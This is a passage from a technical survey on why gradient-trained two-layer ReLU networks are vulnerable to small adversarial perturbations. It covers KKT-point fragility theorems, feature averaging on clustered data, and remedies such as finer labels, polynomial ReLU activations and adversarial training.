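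Some of these neurons may be off before the perturbation. In the robust network, the thresholds keep such neurons far from switching on, but a network that satisfies the KKT conditions can't do this. If neuron $j$ is off at $x_i$, then $x_i$ contributes nothing to $w_j$, so the neuron's input there consists only of cross terms and the bias, and is at least $-(p+1)S_j$. A step of $-\eta u$ raises this input by at least $\eta(d-np)S_j$. The factor $S_j$ cancels, so $\eta=(p+1)/(d-np)$ is enough to bring every such neuron to its threshold, however its weights are scaled. With $n=2{,}500$ orthogonal examples and $d=10{,}000$, we have $p=0$ and $\|u\|=\sqrt n\sqrt d=5{,}000$, so this part of the perturbation has length $5{,}000/10{,}000=0.5$.

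Beyond that point, each neuron with a negative output weight lowers the output. Their combined effect can't be small, because these same neurons must produce an output of $-1$ at each of the 1,250 negative examples. Since the examples are orthogonal, meeting this requirement at one hardly helps at another, so each example must add about $1/d$ to the sum $\sum_j|v_j|S_j$ over these neurons. After allowing for biases, the proof shows that the sum is at least 0.111. Moving by $-\eta u$ then lowers the output by at least $10{,}000\times0.111\,\eta$, so $\eta=0.0009$, a move of length 4.5, is enough to lower it by 1.

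The output at the starting point must also not be too large. Vardi and colleagues show that under their conditions every example has a margin of exactly 1. If an example had a larger margin, its coefficient $\lambda_i$ would be zero, and its output could come only from cross terms and biases. Some other example would then need a coefficient so large that its own margin exceeded 1, but then that coefficient would have to be zero, a contradiction.

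At any KKT point, a perturbation of length about 5 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and one of about 9.5 lowers it to $-1$. The figure of 5 comes from putting the example's values into the individual steps of the proof. The theorem's formula gives $\sqrt{10{,}000/(0.25\times2{,}500)}=4$ before its hidden constant, which is $18\sqrt2$ in the proof's last line. Including that constant would make the bound 102, longer than the inputs themselves. The robust network withstands perturbations of at least 25, so the gap is at least fivefold at a realistic dimension, which few of the theorems about trained networks establish.

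The harmful vector depends only on the training set. Up to sign, it works on every training example and against every KKT point, regardless of the network's width and initialization. On sparse coding data, an attacker could estimate the harmful direction by averaging $yx$ over examples, and $u$ is $n$ times this average. The two proofs therefore lead to the same attack, although one analyzes the start of training and the other the end.

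### Larger data sets and other widths

The condition on $n$ is very restrictive for random data, because two random vectors of length $\sqrt d$ have an inner product of order $\sqrt d$. By a rough estimate, the theorem covers five random examples at $d=1{,}000$ and a dozen at $d=10{,}000$. The figure of 2,500 above holds only for exactly orthogonal examples.

Vardi and colleagues therefore tested much larger training sets. They drew points uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, with $d$ from 100 to 1,000, and gave them random labels. The number of examples ranged from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$, which is about 32,000 at most. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons, then moved the examples along the direction the theorem predicts, which they computed from the examples on the margin. They counted an example as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest.

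In every case, a single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the predicted labels of all the examples on the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. When Vardi and colleagues set $n=d$ and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, the size of the necessary perturbation hardly changed. This suggests that the bound on $n$ is a limitation of the proof more than of the phenomenon, at least for random points with random labels.

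They also proved a version for training sets of any size, in which only the examples with a margin of exactly 1 must be nearly orthogonal. This version allows clusters, but it is hard to tell in advance which examples will have that margin. Both versions cover attacks only on training examples, not on new ones.

### Clustered data and new examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for new examples. They use the cluster model, with $K$ centres of length $\sqrt d$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal and not too numerous:

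$$K\Big(\max_{q\ne r}|\mu_q\cdot\mu_r|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

The training set needs at least $K\ln^2 d$ examples, which is enough that it very likely includes one from each cluster. No method could succeed with many fewer than $K$ examples, because the training set would contain no information about the labels of the clusters it missed. The number of examples must also stay below a bound that grows faster than any power of $d$. In a larger training set, a few examples would fall near centres with the opposite label, and the network would have to fit what amounts to label noise.

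Under these conditions, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly. This holds for any width, even if the network has far more parameters than examples, so the bias of gradient flow prevents harmful overfitting. But there is also a vector $z$, a positive multiple of $\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ (where $y_q$ is the label of cluster $q$), with

$$\|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta^2K}}\right),$$

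such that moving a new example $x$ to $x-yz$ flips the prediction with probability close to 1. Here $\beta$ is the share of clusters with the rarer label. The centres are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart when they are orthogonal, and a hand-built network with $K$ neurons withstands perturbations of $\sqrt d/8$. If $\beta$ is fixed and $K$ grows with $d$, the harmful perturbation becomes a vanishing fraction of both distances.

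In the proof, good accuracy and poor robustness come from the same property of the network. At a KKT point, the neurons with positive output weights, taken together, have a substantial component along every positive centre, and the other neurons have one along every negative centre. The network therefore classifies new examples from all the clusters correctly, but its output also changes when an attacker moves an input slightly along all $K$ centres at once. A linear classifier with weight vector $\frac1d\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ has the same weakness. Its output at each centre is about $\pm1$ and its weight vector has length about $\sqrt{K/d}$, so a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/K}$ can flip the sign of its output.

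Gradient flow produces a network that is less robust than a nearest-neighbour rule, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, which copies the label of the closest training example. If the noise has a length of about 1, this rule is also accurate on new examples, and Frei and colleagues note that flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

Unlike the 2022 theorem, this result covers new examples and allows training sets far larger than $d$. Its bound on the size of the perturbation depends on the number of clusters, whereas the 2022 bound falls as the number of examples grows. Extra examples from known clusters don't matter here because they add no new directions for an attacker to combine. If the noise shrinks to zero, each cluster becomes a single point and the result reduces to the 2022 theorem.

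The constants are a serious limitation, however. With $\sigma=1$, where the noise is as long as the centres, the condition on $K$ allows even two clusters only when $d$ exceeds about 1.4 million. With noise of length 1 and orthogonal centres, it allows 26 clusters at $d=10{,}000$. For balanced labels, the perturbation formula then gives 39, leaving out its hidden constant, while the robust network's guarantee is 12.5, so the theorem shows no gap at this size. At $d=1{,}000{,}000$, the condition allows about 1,800 clusters, the formula gives 47, and the guarantee is 125.

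The condition also makes the data linearly separable with high probability, so the theorem covers only problems that a linear classifier could solve. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, even when no linear classifier can separate the data.

### How far the argument reaches

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights but may not have the smallest weights. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, constructed a training set on which gradient flow from random initial weights has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. In their example, one neuron never changes while the other grows without limit, so the first neuron's share of the weights shrinks to zero. But for linear networks with fully connected layers, they proved that the KKT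 point is always a global optimum.

The fragility theorems still hold, because they apply to every KKT point. The true smallest-weights solution is also a KKT point, so under the same conditions, a better optimizer that found it would produce a network just as vulnerable to the attack.

Other optimizers can have other biases. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the convergence theorem to steepest descent in any norm, which includes methods that use only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. Each method leads to KKT points of a margin problem that measures the size of the weights in that method's norm. The fragility proofs use the KKT conditions for the $\ell_2$ norm, so they don't cover methods that use other norms.

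Maximizing the margin doesn't always produce a fragile network even with ordinary gradient flow. In the example of Smorodinsky and colleagues, with one point on either side of zero, the only possible limit is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\max(0,\,x+1)-\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-x),$$

up to scale, and its boundary is exactly halfway between the points. Each neuron's input is zero at the opposite example, as in the fragile network without biases. But there is only one neuron on each side, so an attacker has no large number of small effects to add up. The gap in the theorems likewise requires many nearly orthogonal examples or clusters.

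The limit of infinite training is harder to assess. To get close to a KKT point, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, and had to raise the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations. By Lyu and Li's convergence rate, the loss of a two-layer network falls like $1/(t\ln t)$ under gradient flow, so reaching $10^{-30}$ would take a time of order $10^{28}$, which is longer than anyone trains at a constant learning rate.

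Still, the fragility must appear after a finite time. At the KKT point, the perturbed examples have outputs of size at least 1 with the wrong sign, and small changes in the direction of the weights can't reverse these signs. Every network late enough in training is therefore vulnerable to the same vector, but the theorems don't give a time for this. They also apply only once the network classifies every training example correctly. Li and colleagues avoid both problems on clustered data by analyzing gradient descent directly from small initial weights.

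## What do neurons learn from clustered data, and can clean training be made robust?

When the data form clusters, clean training from small initial weights gives all neurons with positive output weights nearly the same weight vector, which points along the average of the positive class's cluster centres. The neurons with negative output weights align with the average of the negative centres. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging and proved that it happens within a finite number of steps, whereas the KKT results describe only the limit of infinite training time. The resulting network classifies new examples almost perfectly but is not adversarially robust. On this kind of data, clean training can avoid the problem if each example is labelled with its cluster or if the neurons use a different activation function.

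### The cost of averaging

Take $K$ centres of length 1, all at right angles to each other, with half of them in each class. Let $s_+$ be the sum of the positive centres and $s_-$ the sum of the negative ones, and consider the network

$$f(x)=\max(0,\;s_+\cdot x)-\max(0,\;s_-\cdot x).$$

At a positive centre $\mu_1$ we have $s_+\cdot\mu_1=1$ and $s_-\cdot\mu_1=0$, so the output is 1. Now subtract the vector $r(s_+-s_-)/\sqrt K$, which has length $r$. This lowers the first neuron's input by $r\sqrt K/2$ and raises the second neuron's input by the same amount, so the output becomes

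$$1-\frac{r\sqrt K}{2}-\frac{r\sqrt K}{2}=1-r\sqrt K.$$

The output reaches zero at $r=1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.1 for $K=100$. The attack moves the input by 0.01 along each of the 100 centres. Any two centres are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 0.71 from each. No perturbation shorter than $1/\sqrt K$ can flip the label, because the output changes by at most $\sqrt K$ per unit of distance.

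The halfway boundary is $\sqrt{K/2}$ times as far away as the network's own boundary, a factor of about 7 for 100 clusters and 2.2 for ten. For two clusters the factor is 1, because each class has only one centre and the average is that centre. Feature averaging therefore reduces robustness only when a class contains several clusters. If clean training leads to this network on a mixture with one cluster per class, the network is already as robust as possible.

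### How gradient descent reaches the averages

Li and colleagues use the cluster model with $K$ exactly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$, noise of about the same length, and classes of comparable size. They train only the hidden layer. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that, with high probability, every neuron with a positive output weight ends up with

$$w_j\approx\lambda\sum_{q\text{ positive}}\frac{\mu_q}{\|\mu_q\|^2},$$

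where the factor $\lambda$ is the same for all neurons. The neurons with negative output weights have the same form with the negative centres, and all the biases are close to zero. Clean accuracy tends to 1 as $d$ grows, and robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ tends to 0. A hand-built network with one thresholded neuron per centre withstands perturbations of $\sqrt d/3$ on the same data.

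A single training step shows where the average comes from. If a neuron with output weight $v>0$ is on at a positive example $x_i$, gradient descent adds $\eta\,v\,s_i\,x_i/n$ to its weights, where $s_i=1/(1+e^{y_if(x_i)})$ as before. Since $x_i$ is a centre plus noise, the neuron's component along that centre grows. The components along all positive centres grow equally if the neuron is on at every positive example, the factors $s_i$ are about equal, and the clusters are about the same size, as they are in a large random sample.

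At initialization, the sign of a neuron's input varies randomly across examples. Because the noise has the same norm as the cluster centres, the neuron is active on some examples from every cluster, and the first update gives its weight vector a positive component along every positive centre. If the initial weights are small enough, this component outweighs them, and the neuron is then active on every positive example.

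The loss keeps the factors $s_i$ balanced. An example with a larger margin has a smaller $s_i$, so it contributes less to the updates until the other margins grow to match. Li and colleagues prove by induction that the margins stay nearly equal and the neurons stay active. Updates from negative examples reduce the same neurons' activations on those examples to almost zero, so the neurons' components along negative centres stay small.

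From then on, training increases the overall scale $\lambda$ but hardly changes the directions of the weights, so the network stays as fragile as it was. The margin of every example is about $\lambda$, and each step increases $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to $\eta e^{-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ grows logarithmically with the number of steps. The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li found on sparse coding data are a small addition to each neuron's main feature, whereas here the average makes up nearly the entire neuron.

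The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. Up to constants, it requires $d\ge K^{10}$, at least $K^7$ examples and a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/d^2$. It applies from about $1/\eta$ steps to about $e^{\sqrt K}$ steps. Since $1/\eta\ge d^2\ge K^{20}$, such a range exists only when $K$ is above roughly 46,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and note that they may not be the tightest possible.

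Their simulations show the same averaging at much smaller sizes. With $K=10$, $d=3{,}072$, 1,000 examples and ten neurons, each neuron had nearly equal cosines with all five centres of its class after 100 steps. Averaging persisted when they used 50,000 examples, doubled or halved the signal-to-noise ratio, or gave the centres unequal lengths, but it depended on a small step size and small initial weights. A rough estimate is consistent with this. With an initial standard deviation of 0.00001, a neuron's input starts at about 0.0008, and the first step adds about 0.015. At 0.001, the largest value they tried, the input starts at about 0.08, which is more than the first step adds.

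Theorem 4.6 uses this description of the weights to prove, in Li and colleagues' setting, a conjecture from Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024). The conjecture is that a ReLU network trained by gradient flow from small random weights approaches the function $f$ of the worked example, up to a positive factor. The theorem proves this closeness for all inputs of length $\sqrt d$ at once. Min and Vidal train both layers and assume tight clusters, while Li and colleagues fix the output weights and allow noise vectors as long as the cluster centres.

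### Labels that name the cluster

Suppose that each training example carries the number of its cluster, and not only its class. Li and colleagues then train a network with $K$ outputs $f_1,\dots,f_K$, each the average of a few ReLU neurons without biases. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities,

$$p_q(x)=\frac{e^{f_q(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^K e^{f_l(x)}},$$

and the training loss is the average of $-\log p_q(x)$ for the correct cluster $q$. To answer the original binary question, one adds up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative clusters.

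With these labels, examples from cluster $q$ pull the neurons of output $q$ towards $\mu_q$, and examples from every other cluster, including those in the same class, push them away. Theorem 4.7 shows that each neuron aligns with a single centre. After at least about $K^8/\eta$ steps, under the same conditions on the data and step size as before, the binary classifier has nearly perfect robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt d$. The proof gives a radius of $\sqrt d/10$, and no classifier can guarantee more than about $\sqrt{d/2}$, so the result is optimal up to a factor of about 7.

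The theorem requires longer training than feature averaging does because the outputs must become large compared with $\ln K$. An attacker can raise many wrong outputs slightly at once, and the softmax sums their exponentials, so the correct output must lead each of them by about $\ln K$ to outweigh them all.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues describe a network whose weight vector for output $q$ is $\mu_q$ plus the sum of all centres in its class. This network predicts the clusters almost perfectly and has a tiny loss, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ flips its binary prediction. The positive result therefore depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent as much as the negative one does.

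Li and colleagues tested finer labels on the synthetic clusters and on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The binary tasks were to separate even digits from odd ones in MNIST, and the first five of ten categories of small colour photographs from the last five in CIFAR-10. On the images, they trained ResNet18 networks from scratch with either two or ten labels. Under PGD attacks of increasing $\ell_2$ radius, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on all three data sets. Ten labels also made the image classifiers more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On the synthetic data, finer labels gave slightly more robust networks than adversarial training with an attack radius of 40, the best radius they found.

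The comparison probably understates what finer labels can do. To get a binary prediction from the ten outputs, Li and colleagues added the raw outputs of one class and subtracted those of the other, without the softmax that the theorem uses. Suppose the centres have length 1 and output $q$ is exactly $\max(0,\mu_q\cdot x)$. The difference is then the same kind of network as the fragile one with one neuron per example and no biases, and the distance from a centre to its boundary is

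$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+K/2}}.$$

For $K=10$ this is 0.41, compared with 0.32 for the class averages and 0.71 for the best classifier. The centres in the synthetic data have length 55, so these figures correspond to radii of about 23, 17.5 and 39. Adding up raw outputs loses much of the possible gain.

Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in the weights of an image classifier. They took a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a two-layer ReLU network that had 30 hidden neurons. They then trained only the new part. When they grouped the ten categories into two classes of five, each neuron responded about equally to the average features of all five categories in its class. When each category had its own label, each neuron responded mainly to one category. They saw the same pattern when they trained a two-layer network on image features from CLIP, a model trained to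 match images with captions. In both tests, the features came from an existing model and already separated the ten categories well, so the results provide little evidence about whether a deep network also averages features in its earlier layers.

Finer labels are easy to get when the subclasses are obvious, as when the classes are even and odd digits and the subclasses are the individual digits. For a class such as "cat", the relevant subclasses might be breeds, poses or backgrounds, and it is much less clear which ones an annotator should label.

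### An activation that favours single centres

Min and Vidal's remedy requires no extra labels. In their 2024 paper they replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, which raises each neuron's response to a power $p\ge1$:

$$f_p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\frac{\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$, this is an ordinary ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, each neuron's response equals its ReLU response multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w_j$ and $x$. At $p=3$, a neuron whose cosine with the input is 0.1 therefore gives a hundredth of its ReLU response.

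The power also changes what the neurons align with. When the initial weights are very small, training begins with a phase in which the weight vectors turn but stay short. For a training set that consists of the centres alone, Min and Vidal showed that a neuron with a positive output weight turns approximately towards

$$\sum_{q:\,w\cdot\mu_q>0} y_q\,p\,\cos^{p-1}(\mu_q,w)\;\mu_q.$$

Suppose a neuron's cosines with two positive centres are 0.8 and 0.6. At $p=1$ both centres pull equally hard, so the neuron moves towards their average. At $p=2$ the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the same as the cosines, so the neuron doesn't turn. At $p=3$ the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. This is about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the cosines, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre and eventually aligns with it. For neurons to settle on single centres, $p$ must therefore be greater than 2.

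If one neuron aligns with each centre, the network computes

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{q\text{ positive}}\max(0,\mu_q\cdot x)^p-\sum_{q\text{ negative}}\max(0,\mu_q\cdot x)^p.$$

An attacker who starts at a positive centre can lower that centre's signal from 1 to $1-a$ and raise the negative signals from 0 to $b_q$. The label flips only if $\sum_q b_q^p$ reaches $(1-a)^p$. For $p\ge2$, the sum $\sum_q b_q^p$ is at most $\big(\sum_q b_q^2\big)^{p/2}$, so $\sqrt{\sum_q b_q^2}$ must be at least $1-a$. The perturbation then has length at least

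$$\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}\;\ge\;\frac1{\sqrt2}\approx0.71,$$

however many clusters there are. The table gives the distance from a centre to the boundary for the three kinds of network, with centres of length 1 and equal classes.

| Network | Formula | $K=10$ | $K=100$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Class averages, ReLU | $1/\sqrt K$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| One neuron per centre, ReLU without biases | $1/\sqrt{1+K/2}$ | 0.41 | 0.14 |
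| One neuron per centre, pReLU with $p\ge2$ | $1/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Learning the individual centres is not enough by itself. With 100 clusters and no way to suppress small signals, it increases the radius only from 0.10 to 0.14. The power in a pReLU shrinks small signals, which serves the same purpose as the thresholds in the hand-built networks.

Min and Vidal proved versions of the top and bottom rows for noisy new examples. They conjectured that training aligns neurons with the class averages at $p=1$ and with single cluster centres when $p \geq 3$, provided $p$ is not so large that the responses and gradients almost vanish. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 neurons, the important neurons of the ReLU network ($p=1$) aligned only with the two class averages. At $p=3$ they covered all ten centres, and the network was much more robust to PGD attacks.

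They also trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to recognise the ten MNIST digits. The next table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | $p=1$ (ReLU) | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | $p=4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, size 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, size 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
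| $\ell_2$, size 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| $\ell_2$, size 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |

The gains are large and clean accuracy barely falls, but the theory explains the gains only in part. Each class in this task was a single digit, with no subclasses deliberately merged, and the initial weights were not small. When Min and Vidal trained similar networks to separate even from odd digits, the neurons did not align with individual digits, yet the networks again became more robust as $p$ increased. Much of the gain also appears at $p=2$, where, by the calculation above, neurons have no tendency to align with single centres. I suspect that suppressing small signals matters more here than alignment does.

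In another experiment, they sorted the 256 categories of the Caltech256 photographs into ten arbitrary groups. They passed the photographs through ResNet152, a 152-layer network already trained on other images, and trained pReLU networks on the resulting features to predict the group. Higher powers improved both test accuracy and robustness.

### Gradient flow and the best possible radius

A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the pReLU part of their conjecture for $p>2$, under special conditions on the initial weights, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. The GMM (Gaussian mixture model) here is the cluster model with centres of length 1 at right angles to each other and Gaussian noise of total length about $\alpha$.

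They first showed that no classifier can do better than a radius of $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. If we add the same noise to a positive and a negative centre, the midpoint between the two noisy points is $\sqrt2/2$ away from each, and whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them. If the classes have equally many clusters, we can pair all the centres in this way, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half at this radius.

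The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy on this data also comes very close to this robustness limit. It is nearly the same as choosing the nearest centre. For $K=10$, $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$, Min and Vidal's bound guarantees that it withstands perturbations of size 0.657, except on about three examples in a million.

Their main theorem shows that gradient flow on a pReLU network finds a classifier of nearly the same robustness without adversarial examples. It uses the squared loss $\frac12(y-f_p(x))^2$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, there is a period during training in which the network differs from $F^{(p)}$ by at most $\tilde O(\alpha^2)$ on all inputs of length 1. During this period it withstands perturbations of

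$$\frac{\sqrt2}{2}-\tilde O\big(\alpha^{2/p}\big)$$

on nearly all new examples. The period begins after a time of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$, up to logarithmic factors, and lasts for a time of order at least $1/\alpha$ for $p=3$ and $1/\alpha^2$ for $p\ge4$. Min and Vidal expect the network to go on to converge, but the theorem doesn't cover later times.

The proof follows the weights through two phases. While they are still tiny, each neuron turns towards the centre of its class that was closest to it in angle at the start. Then the weights grow. If $z_q$ is the sum of $\|w_j\|^2$ over the neurons aligned with centre $q$, it approximately follows

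$$\frac{dz_q}{dt}=z_q(1-z_q),$$

so it rises to 1 and stops there. Every centre therefore ends up with the same total weight, as in $F^{(p)}$. With the logistic loss the first phase is essentially the same, but the growth phase follows a harder equation, and Min and Vidal leave that case open.

Every cluster must contribute the same number of training examples, which must be at least of order $1/\alpha^2$ and less than exponential in $1/\alpha^2$. The dimension $d$ must also be at least of order $1/\alpha^2$. The conditions on the initial weights are harder to meet. Each neuron must start with $\|w_j\|=|v_j|$, and the overall scale must be around $\alpha^{8K}$. For ten clusters and $\alpha=0.1$, that is about $10^{-80}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

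Each neuron must also start clearly closer in angle to one centre of its class than to the others, unless it is clearly inactive on all of them, and each centre must be the closest to at least one neuron. In high dimension, random initial weights violate this condition because their cosines with the centres are all of order $1/\sqrt d$, so no centre is clearly the closest. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and an initial scale of $10^{-7}$, gradient descent from random weights still reached the same robust classifier, although the neurons took longer to align. The strictest conditions may therefore come from the proof technique.

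In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to the best possible radius. A ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all fell well short of it. The pReLU network also failed when the initial weights had a variance of 0.25, and when Min and Vidal left out the division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$, even though the network can represent exactly the same functions without it. Changing only a network's activation function may therefore not make it robust, because robustness also depends on how gradient descent changes the weights.

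Finer labels and the pReLU network are both proven to give robustness only when the cluster centres are orthogonal. The proof for finer labels allows an ordinary ReLU hidden layer and noise vectors as long as the centres, but the cluster of every training example must be known. The pReLU network can be trained on binary labels alone, but its proof requires tight clusters and specially chosen initial weights. Neither proof covers a ReLU network trained on only binary labels with several clusters in each class. In that case, robustness has to come from changing the training examples.

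## When does adversarial training provably make the network robust?

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on sparse coding data, adversarial training can make a network robust after clean training has left it fragile. They used the same two-layer ReLU network as in their negative theorem, and adversarial training changes its weights only slightly. In a later theory for a different kind of data, the gain in robustness comes from features that clean training hardly learns.

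### The algorithm and its two guarantees

The algorithm is ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack on every example at each step, but it starts from the weights learned by clean training. The bias stays fixed at its final value from clean training.

Theorem 5.3 takes $k=d^{0.36}$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to

$$r=\frac{1}{k^{0.5+c}},$$

where $c$ is a small constant, so $r$ is close to the best order that any classifier could reach. After about $k^{2+c}/\eta$ further steps with FGM as the attack, the robust error is $o(1)$. Meanwhile the weights have barely moved:

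$$\sum_i\|w_i^{\text{after}}-w_i^{\text{before}}\|^2=o(1)\cdot\sum_i\|w_i^{\text{before}}\|^2 .$$

Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. In their account, clean training already learns most of each robust feature, and adversarial training purifies only a small part of it.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for attacks in general than for FGM. An attack qualifies if it respects the radius and its perturbation is either tiny or doesn't change too abruptly with the input. A network trained against such an attack will classify nearly all fresh examples correctly after that same attack has perturbed them, but it may not be robust to other perturbations. For example, an attack that always returns a perturbation of zero qualifies, but training against it is the same as clean training, which leaves the robust accuracy near zero. With FGM, the guarantee covers every perturbation of length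 up to $r$, including those FGM would never produce.

The bound on the weight change also holds for the zero attack, so it can't by itself show that the dense mixtures disappear. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that they can't say exactly what the final weights are, because training against a bad attack doesn't push the network to remove the mixtures. With FGM, the network's robustness implies that it responds less strongly to the harmful direction $Mw^*$. But by the earlier estimate of the radius, the response only has to shrink by a factor of about $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$, which is 1.4 at $k=d^{0.36}$ and $d=10{,}000$. The theorem therefore guarantees much less than the word "purification" suggests, although the gradients point to a larger effect.

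### Why one gradient step is a strong enough attack

Suppose that no neuron switches on or off when an attacker perturbs $x$. Then the output is linear in the perturbation,

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

and FGM finds the worst perturbation of its length, as it does for a linear classifier. In the one-dimensional example where FGM failed, the harmful perturbation switched on a neuron that had been off.

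Allen-Zhu and Li show that the linear formula stays nearly exact during adversarial training, for nearly all inputs and every allowed $\delta$. Once the loss under FGM is low, the network's output at FGM's point has the right sign and a size of at least 10 for nearly all inputs. The linear formula is off by less than 1, so it gives at least 9 there. Since FGM minimizes the formula, the formula gives at least 9 for every other allowed perturbation, so the network's output is at least 8.

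The formula is accurate because a short perturbation can't shift many neurons by much. Ignoring the mixtures, each dictionary vector is the main feature of only a few pairs of neurons, so the squared shifts of all the pairs add up to about $r^2$. A pair whose input shifts by $s$ crosses its threshold with probability about $s/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise that training adds before the ReLU. Crossing causes an error of at most about $s$. The total error is therefore around $r^2/\sigma$, which is close to $1/\sqrt k$ because both $r$ and $\sigma$ are.

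The mixtures add a further error of order $k^{2.5}/d$, which is why the theorem covers $k$ only up to just below $d^{0.4}$. At $k=d^{0.36}$ this term is $d^{-0.1}$, which is about 0.4 at $d=10{,}000$ and falls below 0.01 only when $d$ exceeds $10^{20}$. The theorem allows the noise in the data to have as large a norm as the signal up to $k\approx d^{0.36}$, but the allowed noise shrinks as $k$ grows beyond that.

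### How the gradient removes the mixtures

Clean training never removes the mixtures because they help slightly on ordinary inputs, but they hurt on perturbed ones. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=40$, which is close to the largest sparsity the theorem covers, the clean-trained network breaks at a radius of about 0.063 by the earlier estimates, while the best possible radius is about 0.158. An attack of length 0.1 should therefore break the clean-trained network but not the most robust one possible.

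FGM moves against the network's input gradient, where the main features contribute a length of about $\sqrt k=6.3$ and the mixtures about $k^2/\sqrt d=16$ along $Mw^*$. Most of the step, 0.093 of its length, therefore goes against $Mw^*$. An active pair's weights now change by $\eta\,s\,y\,(x+\delta)$, and the component of this change along $Mw^*$ is

$$\eta\,s\,\big(|w^*\cdot z|-0.093\,\|Mw^*\|\big)\approx\eta\,s\,(1-9.3).$$

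The perturbation pushes the mixture down about nine times as strongly as the clean input pushes it up. The factor $s$ is also large again, because the attack makes the network misclassify these examples.

The main feature mostly remains. On inputs that activate its pair, the average clean push along it is about $1/k=0.025$, and the perturbation reduces this by roughly 0.007. Once the mixtures are gone, FGM's whole step goes along the features present in the input, and the reduction becomes $r/\sqrt k=0.016$. This is still less than 0.025, but the two would be equal at $r=1/\sqrt k$, so this rough estimate also gives the theorem's limit on the radius.

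*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* explains the benefit of purification through inactive features, which are features the input doesn't contain. If the neurons are impure, an attacker can exploit the weights on these features. This reasoning doesn't require a linear relation between features and labels, so purification should work more widely, according to the paper.

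The convergence proof does not track individual mixtures. It splits each weight vector into a pure part $g_i$, which contains its few large dictionary components and stays fixed, and a remainder. If the on-off pattern of the neurons is fixed, the loss is a convex function of the remainders. The pure network also does nearly as well on perturbed inputs as the clean-trained network did on clean ones. Together these facts give, up to a negligible term,

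$$\|w^{(t+1)}-g\|^2\le\|w^{(t)}-g\|^2-2\eta\,\big(L_{\text{adv}}(w^{(t)})-L_{\text{clean}}-o(1)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the training objective on perturbed examples and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is its value on clean examples at the end of clean training. Whenever the network does badly under attack, a gradient step moves it closer to the pure network.

Each mixture has a squared length of about $k^2/d$, and there are slightly more than $d$ pairs, so the squared distance starts at around $k^2$. Each step reduces it by an amount proportional to the excess loss, so the average excess must be small after somewhat more than $k^2/\eta$ steps.

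This bound is on the average over the training steps, whereas Theorem 5.3 in the main text is about the last network. Allen-Zhu and Li say that more work would extend the bound to all training lengths of the same order. A user could also measure the loss under FGM on fresh examples and keep a network with a low loss, since the argument from linearity then applies to that network.

### Small changes to every coordinate

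Theorem 5.4 gives the corresponding result for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Clean training leaves the network fragile at a radius of about $1/k^2$, while adversarial training with FGM makes it robust to every perturbation up to about $1/k^{1.75}$. For $k=27$, these radii are 0.0014 and 0.0031, which differ by a factor of $k^{1/4}\approx2.3$. The hand-built thresholded network tolerates perturbations of order $1/k$, or 0.037, so the theorem leaves most of the possible improvement unproved.

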